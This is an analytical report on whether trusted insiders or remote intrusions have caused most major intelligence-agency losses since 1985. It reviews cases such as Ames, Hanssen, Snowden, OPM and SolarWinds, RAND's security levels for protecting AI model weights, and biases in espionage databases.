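# Insiders and remote intrusion as causes of major intelligence agency losses

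## The claim about insiders and the terms needed to test it

Intelligence agencies sometimes lose the secrets they gather and guard for governments, such as the names of their agents, their eavesdropping methods, and their tools for breaking into computers. In the best-known cases, the loss began with someone the agency had trusted. Aldrich Ames sold CIA secrets to Moscow until the FBI arrested him in 1994. Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow from inside the FBI until 2001. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, worked for Cuba from 1985 to 2001, and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave a vast collection of documents to journalists in 2013. Far fewer of the famous cases involve an outsider who broke in over a network. Most of the public record concerns American agencies, so any pattern in it mainly describes them.

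Officials and security consultants have argued from these cases that most grave losses of intelligence agencies came from trusted people, so anyone who guards a comparable secret should worry about insiders first. Axios' *What the FBI learned from its worst spy disaster* (2019) applied this lesson to business, quoting Eric O'Neill, who had worked on the Hanssen investigation, as saying that insiders "already have the keys to the kingdom". Bill Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, said in an Associated Press interview that Claims Journal (2016) ran that the reforms after Snowden were working well, but that anyone who woke up one day and decided to steal government data would still succeed.

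Agencies have also acted on this lesson. CNN (2023) reported that, after the Ames and Hanssen cases, the CIA and the FBI strengthened their programmes for monitoring staff. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat* page describes a task force that helps the rest of the US executive branch build such programmes.

A list of famous spies cannot establish the claim, because it excludes hackers by definition. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, named the Walker and Conrad rings, James Hall, George Trofimoff, Ames and Hanssen as the more damaging Soviet-bloc agents of the last two decades of the Cold War. All of these cases centred on insiders, but several of the men served in the armed forces rather than in an intelligence agency.

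### Why AI developers care about this history

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's capabilities. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's monitoring, and remove its safeguards with a little further training. The thief also avoids most of the expense. By 2024 estimates, training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

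A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) sets out what it would take to protect the weights of the most advanced AI models from theft. As part of its argument, it notes that organisations that had invested heavily in security still suffered severe breaches, and it lists multiple US intelligence agencies as its first example. The press reports it cites for them, both from 2017, concern exposed NSA secrets and a trove of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, went further and said that most US national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches.

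That argument does not depend on who took the material or how. If the NSA and the CIA could not protect their own secrets, a technology company has reason to doubt its defences. The route matters when the company decides where to spend its money, because vetting staff and patching internet-facing servers address different threats. Some measures help with both. Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights, for example, also hampers an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. But companies must still divide a limited budget, and RAND's experts, who broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, were advising on how to do so. INSA, an association of people and firms in US intelligence, updated its paper on insider theft in 2025, partly because AI was progressing so quickly.

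RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defended systems by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level corresponds to the operational capacity with the same number, so a system at SL3 can likely stop attackers at OC3 and below. The efforts in the table are Nevo's rough figures for a single operation.

| Pair | Attacker | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 / OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
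| SL2 / OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 / OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| SL4 / OC4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
| SL5 / OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion |

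Nevo explained that insiders are ranked with criminal gangs because many of the same defences work against both and defending against each costs about the same. The scale measures an attacker's resources rather than its method, so a state agency at OC4 or OC5 may break in over a network, bribe an employee, or do both. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some well behind. She co-leads an industry task force on SL5 and gave this as her own judgement, since the companies do not publish their levels. If she was right, most of the laboratories had not quite reached SL3, the level at which RAND's scheme begins to defend against insiders.

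### The routes by which a secret leaves

An insider is a person who misuses or mishandles access that the organisation gave them, whether as an employee, a contractor or a partner. Hanssen did much of his later spying at a computer, but he was an insider rather than a hacker because the FBI had given him the access he used. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that between 1999 and his arrest he relied heavily on improper use of the FBI's own case system.

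Remote intrusion means entry into an organisation's computers over a network by someone without authorised access. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers whom analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted a back door into updates of a widely used network-management program. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers planted further malware in more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and the State Department. Entry with a stolen password also counts as remote intrusion, because the intruder has no authority to use it. The intruders who took tens of millions of security-clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management used a subcontractor's credential, according to RAND.

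Technical compromise covers losses from broken ciphers, intercepted traffic and flawed equipment, which can happen without a traitor or a break-in to the agency's computers. For example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products, which gave them access to the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades.

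In a mixed case, the loss requires both an insider's act and an outsider's intrusion or technical attack. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is an example, although its purpose was sabotage rather than theft. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that a mechanic with access to the site had allegedly plugged in the USB device that carried it. The attackers used this method because the site's network was closed, or air-gapped, meaning that it had no physical connection to the internet. Software updates and data still have to be moved into and out of a closed network, usually on USB sticks, which can also carry malware, so closing a network makes an attack much harder but not impossible.

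Some losses have no established route. Chinese hackers acquired an NSA exploit called EpMe and used it for at least four years before anyone discovered it. RAND mentions the acquisition but does not say how it happened. The route of such a loss should be labeled "unknown."

### Four kinds of insider

A recruited spy passes secrets covertly to a foreign service. The term includes spies who volunteer, as Hanssen did, as well as those a service approaches, as Cuban intelligence approached Montes after she had spoken openly against US policy in Central America. A leaker gives secrets to the press or the public, as Snowden did, and so usually reveals that a loss has happened, which a spy who hopes to go on spying tries to avoid.

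A careless handler intends no harm. For example, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop, which was stolen. A placed candidate already works for another country's intelligence service when the agency hires him. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby as a young man and steered him towards the most sensitive parts of the British state, where he became a senior officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service (RAND's report puts him in MI5, the domestic one). Nevo could not tell Rodriguez and Harris how common such placements are, because both sides prefer not to discuss them.

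Authorities disagree about whether carelessness counts as an insider cause. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article on British policing, quotes the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. That definition excludes honest mistakes. Yet NPSA's *insider risk mitigation digital learning* material counts people who make mistakes or are tricked as insider threats, and warns that accidents can do as much damage as malice. RAND accepts that a large part of insider risk is non-malicious but classifies it under other headings, such as social engineering and faulty configuration. Typing a password into a forged login page is therefore an insider event under one scheme and the start of a remote intrusion under another. Because this choice can change the count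 even when the facts are the same, a finding that insiders are the main cause is more reliable if it still holds when cases of carelessness are excluded.

### Three readings of the same pattern

If the public record does hold many more insider cases than intrusions, the reason may be that insiders really are the main cause of losses. An agency has to give its employees access in order to function, and an employee is already past the guards, knows which files matter and looks like any other colleague. An intruder has to find a way in, locate the material and get it out, all without being noticed. If so, an AI developer is right to copy the agencies' worry about insiders.

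Alternatively, insider cases may be easier to discover and prosecute. An agency has a suspected employee's name and personnel file, the police can usually reach him, and a trial makes the case public. A hacker working for a foreign state rarely stands trial, and the agency he hacked has good reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. They cannot show their evidence, and their testimony does not cover how many spies also escape notice. Some of the spies in a set of historical case studies by Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, were never suspected, and according to HSToday, other damaging spies will probably never become known.

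Whether the claim holds depends on the disclosure rate of each route, which is the share of its losses that become public with the right cause attached. Suppose the record shows 40 insider losses and 10 intrusions. If half of all insider losses are disclosed but only one in eight intrusions is, the true totals are equal, at 80 each, despite the fourfold difference in the record.

Another possible explanation is that agencies have blocked remote intrusion, leaving insiders as the remaining route. Agencies keep much of their most sensitive material on closed networks. If so, a shortage of successful intrusions would reflect good defences, and it would not apply to a company whose model serves customers over the internet, as RAND assumes frontier models normally do. A survey figure quoted by Axios fits this explanation but supports it only weakly. In 2016, respondents attributed 27% of cyberattacks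 to known or suspected insiders, which leaves nearly three-quarters attributed to outsiders or to no one in particular. However, the survey counted attacks rather than grave losses, and a count of cyberattacks misses employees who remove paper documents.

These explanations can all be partly true. Agencies may have kept out most intruders, concealed some of the intrusions that succeeded, and still have suffered more from their own staff than from outsiders. The advice to AI developers depends on how much each explanation contributes. If insider cases dominate mainly because they are easier to see, the public cases give little guidance on how a thief would try to steal model weights. If closed networks explain most of the pattern, a developer with connected systems should expect both the agencies' insider problem and an intrusion problem that the agencies have largely contained.

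### People, incidents, documents, damage

The size of the pattern also depends on the unit of counting. Snowden was one person and, by most counts, one incident. According to the House intelligence committee's findings, as summarised by Oleson (2021), he gave journalists some 1.5 million documents. Montes gave Cuba the identities of undercover American officers there, a list that might fill only a page. Snowden's case is therefore far larger than hers if the unit is documents, but the two are equal if it is people. *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, Herbig's Pentagon-sponsored study of the years 1947 to 2007, counts individual spies, a unit with no obvious equivalent when a team abroad carries out the intrusion remotely.

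Damage is closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to measure. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2014 that Snowden's leaks were the most "massive and damaging theft of intelligence" in American history, as Simeone (2014) reported in *Clapper*. He said this about seven months after the leaks began, while they were still going on. The House committee made the narrower claim that this was the most damaging public release, a category that excludes spies because they pass on secrets privately. Hanssen has been called the most damaging spy in the history of the FBI, but that description covers only one agency.

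Official threat rankings do not separate the insider and remote routes either. The Los Angeles Times' *Report puts Snowden-like leaks as the No. 2 threat to U.S. security* (2014) shows that the intelligence community's review that year ranked unauthorised disclosures and data theft by foreign states together in second place. Intrusions are also hard to count. SolarWinds can be counted as one operation, as more than 200 penetrated organisations, or as 18,000 with a back door. A table with one row for SolarWinds and one for Hanssen treats the two as equal.

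## Major losses since 1985, counted by route

Existing lists of spies are not enough to determine which route causes the most major losses. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) extended her earlier study to 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, including people who broke export-control laws or stole companies' trade secrets. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, the authorities stopped about a quarter before they had passed anything on. Herbig also noted that governments could now steal secrets directly over networks, which threatened to make spies obsolete.

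Comparing the routes requires a list of losses instead. A loss counts as major if it meets three conditions:

1. The victim was an intelligence agency, or a system that held an agency's core secrets.
2. Public documents or press reports describe the loss.
3. An official assessment, a court record, or a serving or former senior official called the damage grave, or used words of similar weight.

A top secret classification does not by itself show that a loss caused grave damage. US rules apply it to information whose disclosure could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage". If classification were the test, leaking a single top secret page would count as grave damage, while stealing millions of unclassified personnel files by hacking might not.

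RAND used a looser test when it listed ways to steal model weights. It included an attack method if several experts said real examples existed, even when the evidence was not public. That works for a list of possible attacks, but a count needs individual cases, which such testimony does not provide.

The starting date also affects the result. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson 2017) cites research that identified 541 clandestine Soviet agents in the United States between 1940 and 1950. A count that began then would favour insiders simply because there were no computer networks to break into. By the mid-1980s both routes were open. The FBI and other agencies arrested eleven Americans for espionage in 1985, and the next year a computer manager at a laboratory in Berkeley began tracing an intruder who turned out to be a West German selling what he found to the KGB.

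Each loss is classified by how the secret left the agency's custody. A contractor who takes a classified hard drive home is an insider case, whether or not he shows it to anyone. If a foreign service then hacks his home computer and steals the files, the case is mixed. Hackers who enter through a supplier's system are remote intruders unless someone at the supplier helped them.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

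Two recent losses qualify, both intrusions into the FBI, which is a counterintelligence agency as well as a police force. On 17 February 2026 the bureau noticed unusual activity on an unclassified system. The system held personal details of people under investigation and records of whom suspects had called and what they had contacted online, but not the content of those communications. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, cited a source who linked the incident to the management of wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants.

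By early April the FBI had declared a "major incident". *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) explained that the law reserves this category for breaches that could demonstrably harm national security, foreign relations or the economy, or that put personal data at significant risk. The intruders had come in through an outside vendor, and several news outlets named China as the suspect. The declaration is an official assessment, but it is fairly weak evidence of a major loss because the category covers harm that may never happen.

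In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into an FBI portal for job applicants and took Social Security numbers, home addresses and emergency contacts. Lyngaas and Perez, in *FBI grapples with fallout from massive data breach*, reported that the stolen data covered staff in sensitive units working on China and Russia. The bureau assumed the thieves had data on every employee. In NPR's *FBI hunting the hackers who stole its employees' sensitive data* (2026), a former senior FBI official said the breach could be on a par with the 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Sherman (2026) was blunter in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, but he wrote as a commentator, so this report counts the breach as a major loss based on the former official's assessment. The FBI had not established whether the hackers got in through third-party software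 or its own systems, but either route would be a remote intrusion.

Three other intrusions fall short of the rule:

- According to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), hackers entered a system for analysing public material, affecting the CIA and at least two other spy agencies. People familiar with the breach said that it had not put classified material at risk, and an official reported no disruption to critical capabilities.
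- The same article describes a hack of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces share. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there was no cause for alarm.
- SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* covers an intrusion into a contracting website of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Sources said that it had exposed information about a CIA technology programme, but no official has described the damage as grave.

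Two alleged or convicted leakers also narrowly miss being counted. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, photographed two top secret documents about a foreign ally's plans against an adversary, and they appeared on social media in October 2024. SpaceWar's *Ex-CIA analyst gets three years in prison for sharing top secret information* quotes a Justice Department official who called the material some of the nation's most closely held secrets, which describes the documents' sensitivity but not the leak's effects.

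The other is Ian Brinksman. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his arrest in October in *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Investigators allege that his girlfriend published articles mirroring classified reports at least five times, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). Hindustan Times' *FBI arrests Ian Brinksman, government contractor accused of leaking classified defense information* (2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, on the "grave risks" of unauthorised releases in general. The charge against Brinksman remains an allegation.

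### Twenty-three losses

The confidence ratings in the table apply only to how the route was coded. Confidence is high if a court or government has established how the material left, medium if the coding depends on an untested charge, press reports or an incomplete official account, and low if serious rival explanations remain.

| Case and year exposed | Victim | What was lost | Route | Public record | Confidence |
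|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1985 | US Navy | Keys to cipher machines, sold to Moscow | Insider | Guilty plea; Herbig | High |
| Pollard, 1985 | US naval intelligence | Intelligence reports, passed to Israel | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
| Ames, 1994 | CIA | Names of agents in the Soviet bloc | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
| Hanssen, 2001 | FBI | Agents' names and counterintelligence files | Insider | Guilty plea; inspector general's review | High |
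| Montes, 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Names of undercover officers | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
| Military malware infection, 2008 | US Central Command | Unknown; malware reached classified networks | Mixed | Deputy defence secretary's account | Medium |
| Manning, 2010 | US Army | War logs and diplomatic cables | Insider | Court-martial | High |
| Delisle, 2012 | Canadian naval intelligence | Canadian and allied intelligence, sold to Russia | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
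| Snowden, 2013 | NSA | Surveillance documents | Insider | His own account; House committee | High |
| OPM, 2015 | US government personnel office | Security-clearance records | Remote | Official statements; NPR | High |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016 | NSA | Hacking tools | Unknown | The published tools | Low |
| Martin, 2016 | NSA | About 50 terabytes, kept at home | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
| Vault 7, 2017 | CIA | Hacking tools | Insider | Conviction at trial | High |
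| Covert communications, 2017 | CIA | Agents in China and Iran | Unknown | Press reports citing officials | Low |
| Pho, 2017 | NSA | Classified files and tools, taken home | Mixed | Guilty plea; press reports of a later theft | Medium |
| Russian hacking group, 2018* | Russian foreign intelligence | Sight of its operations, gained by the Dutch | Remote | Dutch press reports | Medium |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | US government departments | E-mail and unclassified files | Remote | Official alerts | High |
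| Linke, 2022 | BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | Internal documents, allegedly passed to Russia | Insider | Treason charge | Medium |
| Teixeira, 2023 | US Air National Guard intelligence wing | Assessments of the war in Ukraine and other matters, posted online | Insider | Guilty plea | High |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | US telephone companies | Call records and data on court-ordered wiretaps | Remote | FBI statements; Reid and colleagues | High |
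| VSSE, 2025* | Belgian state security service | E-mail and staff data | Remote | Press reports; judicial inquiry | Medium |
| FBI surveillance records, 2026 | FBI | Access to call data and details of investigation subjects | Remote | Thomas | Medium |
| FBI staff records, 2026 | FBI | Personal data on employees and applicants | Remote | Lyngaas and Perez; NPR | High |

Several of these cases fit the rule only loosely. John Walker served in the Navy, but the cipher keys he sold came from the NSA. Chelsea Manning was an intelligence analyst with a combat brigade in Iraq, and much of what she took belonged to the State Department. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, hoarded secret files for about two decades. Prosecutors stressed the length and scale of the theft, but they never showed that he gave anything to anyone. Carsten Linke's case is included because German prosecutors charged him with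 an especially serious case of treason.

The OPM and SolarWinds cases are also borderline. OPM is not an intelligence agency, but its files contained personal details about people with access to agencies' secrets. The federal cybersecurity agency said the SolarWinds hack posed a grave risk, but no public evidence shows that the hackers reached an intelligence agency's classified files.

The two asterisks mark intrusions that no official of the victim government has publicly called grave. Belgian prosecutors opened an inquiry into the VSSE theft but did not publicly estimate the damage, and Russia has not acknowledged the Dutch operation. A strict reading would exclude both, but the count includes them because they are two of the few intrusions against foreign agencies.

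The table is far from complete. It omits three insiders who would probably qualify: Ronald Pelton, who sold NSA secrets from memory after resigning; Edward Lee Howard, who fled to Moscow after the CIA dismissed him; and Harold Nicholson, who sold the identities of CIA trainees to Russia. A fuller list would therefore tend to widen the insiders' lead. It would also still be mainly American, since only four of the 23 victims in the table belonged to another country.

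### What happens to the count under other assumptions

Insiders account for 12 of the 23 losses, or 52%, and remote intrusions for 7, or 30%. Two losses had mixed routes, and the route of the other two is unknown. No loss is purely a technical compromise, although the loss of the CIA's covert communications may prove to be one.

| Count | Losses | Insider | Remote | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
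| All cases | 23 | 12 (52%) | 7 (30%) | 2 (9%) | 2 (9%) |
| Without OPM and SolarWinds | 21 | 12 (57%) | 5 (24%) | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Intelligence organisations only | 17 | 10 (59%) | 4 (24%) | 1 (6%) | 2 (12%) |
| Mixed and unknown counted as insider | 23 | 16 (70%) | 7 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed and unknown counted as remote | 23 | 12 (52%) | 11 (48%) | 0 | 0 |
| Five gravest losses | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0 | 0 | 1 (20%) |

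The count limited to intelligence organisations excludes Walker, Manning, the 2008 infection and Salt Typhoon, as well as OPM and SolarWinds. It includes military intelligence units, such as those where Jonathan Pollard, Jeffrey Delisle and Jack Teixeira worked. The insiders' share barely changes, because the excluded cases include both insiders and intrusions.

The four cases without a clear single route matter much more. If all four are counted as insider cases, insiders outnumber intruders by 16 to 7. If all four are counted as break-ins, the lead shrinks to 12 to 11, and excluding Martin, because nobody is known to have received the files he hoarded, would then leave a tie at 11 each. Neither extreme is likely to be right, but in this table the claim that insiders cause "most" major losses could depend on whether Martin is counted.

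There is no neutral way to choose the five gravest losses. The row uses Ames, Hanssen, Walker, Snowden and the CIA's covert communications, based on reported deaths and officials' statements about the scale of the damage. Someone who cared more about long-term exposure and leaked hacking tools might replace Walker and Hanssen with OPM and the Shadow Brokers. That list would have two insiders, one intrusion and two losses whose route is unknown, so insiders would no longer be a majority.

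Relaxing the rule also changes each route's share of the losses. With the five recent near misses added, insiders would account for 14 of 28 losses (50%) and intrusions for 10 (36%). With Pelton, Howard and Nicholson added instead, insiders would account for 15 of 26 (58%) and intrusions for 27%.

Insiders outnumber remote intruders in all six rows of the recount. Known intrusions are still too numerous to dismiss, making up about a quarter or more of every count except that of the five gravest losses. The table does not support a precise ratio. Insiders caused 12 of the 19 losses with a clear single route, and even if those 19 were a random sample of all such losses, the true insider share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The sample is not random, because it includes only losses that someone discovered and made public.

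The routes differ more sharply in what was taken than in their totals. On the public evidence, none of the seven remote intrusions took secrets from a Western intelligence agency's own classified network. The intruders took personnel files, e-mail and surveillance records from connected systems or, in the Dutch case, watched Russian hackers at work. Insiders, by contrast, repeatedly took classified files. The Shadow Brokers case would be an exception if a hacker turned out to have stolen the tools from the NSA's internal systems.

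Intrusions have also made up a growing share of the losses over time. All five losses exposed between 1985 and 2001 involved insiders. Of the eleven losses from 2008 to 2018, five were insider cases, two were intrusions, and four were mixed or unknown. Since 2020, five of the seven losses have been intrusions, and the other two were the insider cases of Linke and Teixeira.

This may mean that the main threat has shifted to remote intrusion as governments have put more of their records on connected systems. It may also partly reflect which losses become public quickly. The FBI had to notify Congress within seven days of designating the February intrusion a major incident, and ShinyHunters advertised its own theft. A spy recruited in 2024 could easily remain unknown for another decade. The recent figures also depend on how the operations are divided. Reid and colleagues reported that it was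 unclear whether the FBI's February incident was connected to Salt Typhoon. If it was, the two rows might describe one campaign.

### Why the damage has no common unit

Weighting each loss by its damage would be better than counting them all equally, but the losses differ in kind as well as size.

Deaths are one measure of these losses, but they are hard to assign to a single spy or failure. Ames's disclosures led to the execution of at least ten agents. Press accounts of the number of sources killed after the CIA's covert communications failed in China range from about a dozen to about thirty. Ames and Hanssen both named Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, two KGB officers who were working for the Americans and whom the Soviet Union executed. Adding up the agents each man betrayed would count these two victims twice, and they might have been executed even if only one of the spies had named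 them.

Surveillance of an agency's staff can also get people killed, even if no files are stolen. According to Lyngaas and Perez, the Justice Department's inspector general found that a Mexican drug cartel hired a hacker in or around 2018. The hacker tracked a senior FBI official through Mexico City's camera system, and the cartel used the information to kill potential informants. This case is not in the table because the cartel learned whom the official was meeting by watching him, not by taking the FBI's secrets. It nonetheless did more harm to people than many of the losses in the table.

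The number of documents taken is a poor guide to harm, though documents are easier to count than deaths. Manning gave WikiLeaks some 700,000 files. At her sentencing hearing, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage said he knew of nobody who had been killed because the leaked war logs named them. Martin took far more data, perhaps 50 terabytes, and may have shown it to no one. Rahman leaked only two documents, but they revealed an ally's plans. The units also vary from case to case. Officials described the documents Pollard took by the space they would fill, about 360 cubic feet.

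Some of the worst damage was hypothetical, which makes the cases hard to rank. Walker's cipher keys let Moscow read American naval messages for years, and the US Navy's director of naval intelligence told a court that the betrayal could have had war-winning consequences for the Soviet side. Since no such war took place, an assessor who counts only what happened would rank the case well below Ames, while one who counts the danger might put it first. Delisle presents the same problem. Canadian intelligence called the damage from his sales to Russia severe and irreparable, but there is no public list of what Russia did with the material.

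When an agency loses a hacking tool, it can no longer rely on the tool once defenders know about it, and criminals or other states can use any published copy. An exploit released by the Shadow Brokers helped spread WannaCry, the 2017 malware that disrupted British hospitals. An assessment that covered only the NSA's lost capability would leave out the harm to those hospitals.

Stolen personal data may cause harm slowly and in combination with other data. Lyngaas and Perez reported that officials feared someone could match the FBI records with earlier stolen files to identify agents in sensitive jobs. NPR reported that some retired undercover employees might need to move or change their names if the data became public. An agency that loses an officer abroad years later may be unable to tell whether such data exposed him.

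An agency can price new cipher equipment, a rebuilt tool or a family's relocation, but it cannot sensibly price the execution of an agent or the loss of a potential source who read about Snowden and decided never to come forward. The damage also depends heavily on who receives the information. A list of names is worth a great deal to the Russian counterintelligence service but little to an extortionist who wants a press release corrected.

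Relying on official descriptions of the damage does not solve the problem, because the people who give them have interests of their own. Prosecutors seeking a long sentence have reason to emphasise how much harm an insider did. An agency embarrassed by a hack has reason to reassure the public, as Clayton did after the FBI database hack. If officials describe comparable losses more gravely when there is a defendant in court, a rule based on their descriptions will admit more insiders than intruders. Leakers are an exception, since publication lets outsiders examine at least some of the material.

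Comparing losses of the same kind avoids some of these difficulties. Insiders caused all seven losses that consisted mainly of classified documents or reports (Pollard, Manning, Delisle, Snowden, Martin, Linke and Teixeira), and insiders were also responsible for the sale of cipher keys. They caused three of the four losses that exposed agents or undercover officers, and the route of the fourth remains unsettled. Remote intruders caused all six losses of personnel records, e-mail or communications data. The route therefore seems to depend heavily on what the thief wanted and where the victim kept it.

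Hacking tools are the closest counterpart to model weights, because a thief can copy and run both. Three losses in the table consisted largely of such tools, and neither insiders nor remote intrusion clearly caused more of them. An insider took the Vault 7 material, Pho's case involved both routes, and nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained their tools.

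## How prosecution shapes the espionage databases

A guilty plea, a court-martial or a jury's verdict confirms the route in ten of the twelve insider losses counted above. The evidence for the seven remote intrusions comes from official statements and press reports, not convictions. Researchers who compile larger databases of spies also depend heavily on the courts, so most of the people in those databases are those the police could arrest.

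The main dataset on American spies belongs to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon founded in 1986 because of the Walker case. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. By 2017, when Herbig published the fourth, the total had reached 209. The researchers worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and other open sources, and they included anyone who met one of five criteria:

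1. A court convicted the person of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy, or the person admitted intending to commit it.
2. Prosecutors brought a case, but the person committed suicide before it ended.
3. Clear evidence of espionage existed but nobody prosecuted, for example because the person defected, died, received immunity or retired under an arrangement with the authorities.
4. Clear evidence existed and the first charges related to espionage, but a plea bargain reduced them to something else, such as mishandling classified information.
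5. Prosecutors charged the person with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and evidence showed that he or she had gathered information and passed it on, or meant to.

These criteria do not require a conviction. Even so, 181 of the 205 people whose sentences Herbig reports went to prison.

### The people in PERSEREC's data

Herbig divides the 209 into three cohorts by the year in which each person began spying, not the year of arrest.

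| Share of each cohort | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held no security clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Held a top secret clearance or higher | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Worked in communications or intelligence | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| Served in the armed forces | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
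| Passed information to someone | 91% | 61% | 72% |

The share of people without a clearance more than doubled between the first cohort and the last. Of the 62 people without one, 21 relied on an accomplice with access, 16 passed only unclassified information, and ten drew on their memory of earlier work. Gwendolyn Myers, who worked for a time at a bank in Washington, transcribed secrets for Cuba that her husband brought home from the State Department. The data counts the couple as two people, although all the secrets came through his access.

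Volunteers outnumbered recruits in every cohort, but this may partly reflect who gets caught. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassy entrances and tries to tap embassy telephones. Spies whom a foreign service has chosen and trained can avoid that step, so recruits could make up a larger share of all spies than of known ones.

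The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on, so about a quarter of the people in the data caused no known loss of secrets. This was most common among those who began in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. The share of people who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first cohort to 18% in the last, a trend that Herbig calls heartening. Part of the fall may not be real, because a careful spy who began in 2005 might still have been spying undetected when the study ended.

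Many of the 209 never worked for an intelligence agency. Only 60 had jobs in communications or intelligence, a category broad enough to include naval radio operators such as Walker. Another 46 had jobs with no obvious connection to espionage, among them a shoe salesman, a Taekwondo instructor and a clerk in a pizza parlour. The case of John Reece Roth, a physics professor in Tennessee, has little bearing on how the CIA or the NSA loses secrets. He is in the data because he broke export-control law by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on technology for Air Force drones.

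A foreign intruder cannot appear in the data because PERSEREC counts only American citizens. Hassan Abujihaad, an American sailor, sent classified plans for the movements of a Navy battle group to a jihadist website in London. Herbig counts him among the 209, but not Babar Ahmad, the Briton who ran the website and had the plans at his home. She describes the OPM theft, which she attributes to China, but it adds nobody to her total.

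Herbig acknowledges the other gap, writing that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has made public and still more that nobody has uncovered. A deeper problem with using her data to compare routes is that they count spies but not hackers, even though she remarks that network theft was "threatening to make spies obsolete." If foreign governments had switched entirely from recruiting Americans to hacking, the data would show only a fall in spies, which a reader might mistake for better security. The number of known spies did fall, from 32 who began in the 2000s to seven who began between 2010 and 2015. The data cannot show whether there were fewer spies, whether hackers had taken over some of their work, or whether the authorities had not yet caught the rest.

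### Why insiders reach court and foreign hackers rarely do

An American insider usually lives where the FBI can watch, question and arrest him. The bureau can also test its suspicions by having an agent pose as a foreign intelligence officer. In 2009 an undercover agent posing as a Cuban approached Gwendolyn Myers's husband, Kendall, who had retired from the State Department two years earlier. Kendall told the agent it would be fun to get back into spying. The FBI arrested the couple that June, and both pleaded guilty in November. At least ten people in Herbig's last cohort met someone in a hotel room to hand over information. The FBI favours hotel rooms for stings because it can record the conversation there.

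Plea bargains make it easier to turn an arrest into a public conviction. According to Herbig, prosecutors often accept them in exchange for information, or because they lack the evidence that some espionage laws require. Plea bargains also keep classified material and counterintelligence methods out of open court. Without them, the government would probably have to drop some cases to protect the secrets the defendant was accused of betraying.

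A plea bargain can obscure what the defendant did. Brian Orr, a former computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold technical data to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China. The data could have helped someone disrupt or destroy the network controlling military satellites. Orr pleaded guilty to retaining stolen government property and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. A search limited to espionage convictions would miss his case, but PERSEREC included it.

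Prosecutors' choices also affect how many cases there seem to be, so an increase in cases does not necessarily mean more spying. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade. Herbig suggests that they prefer this charge because it requires less proof of the defendant's state of mind.

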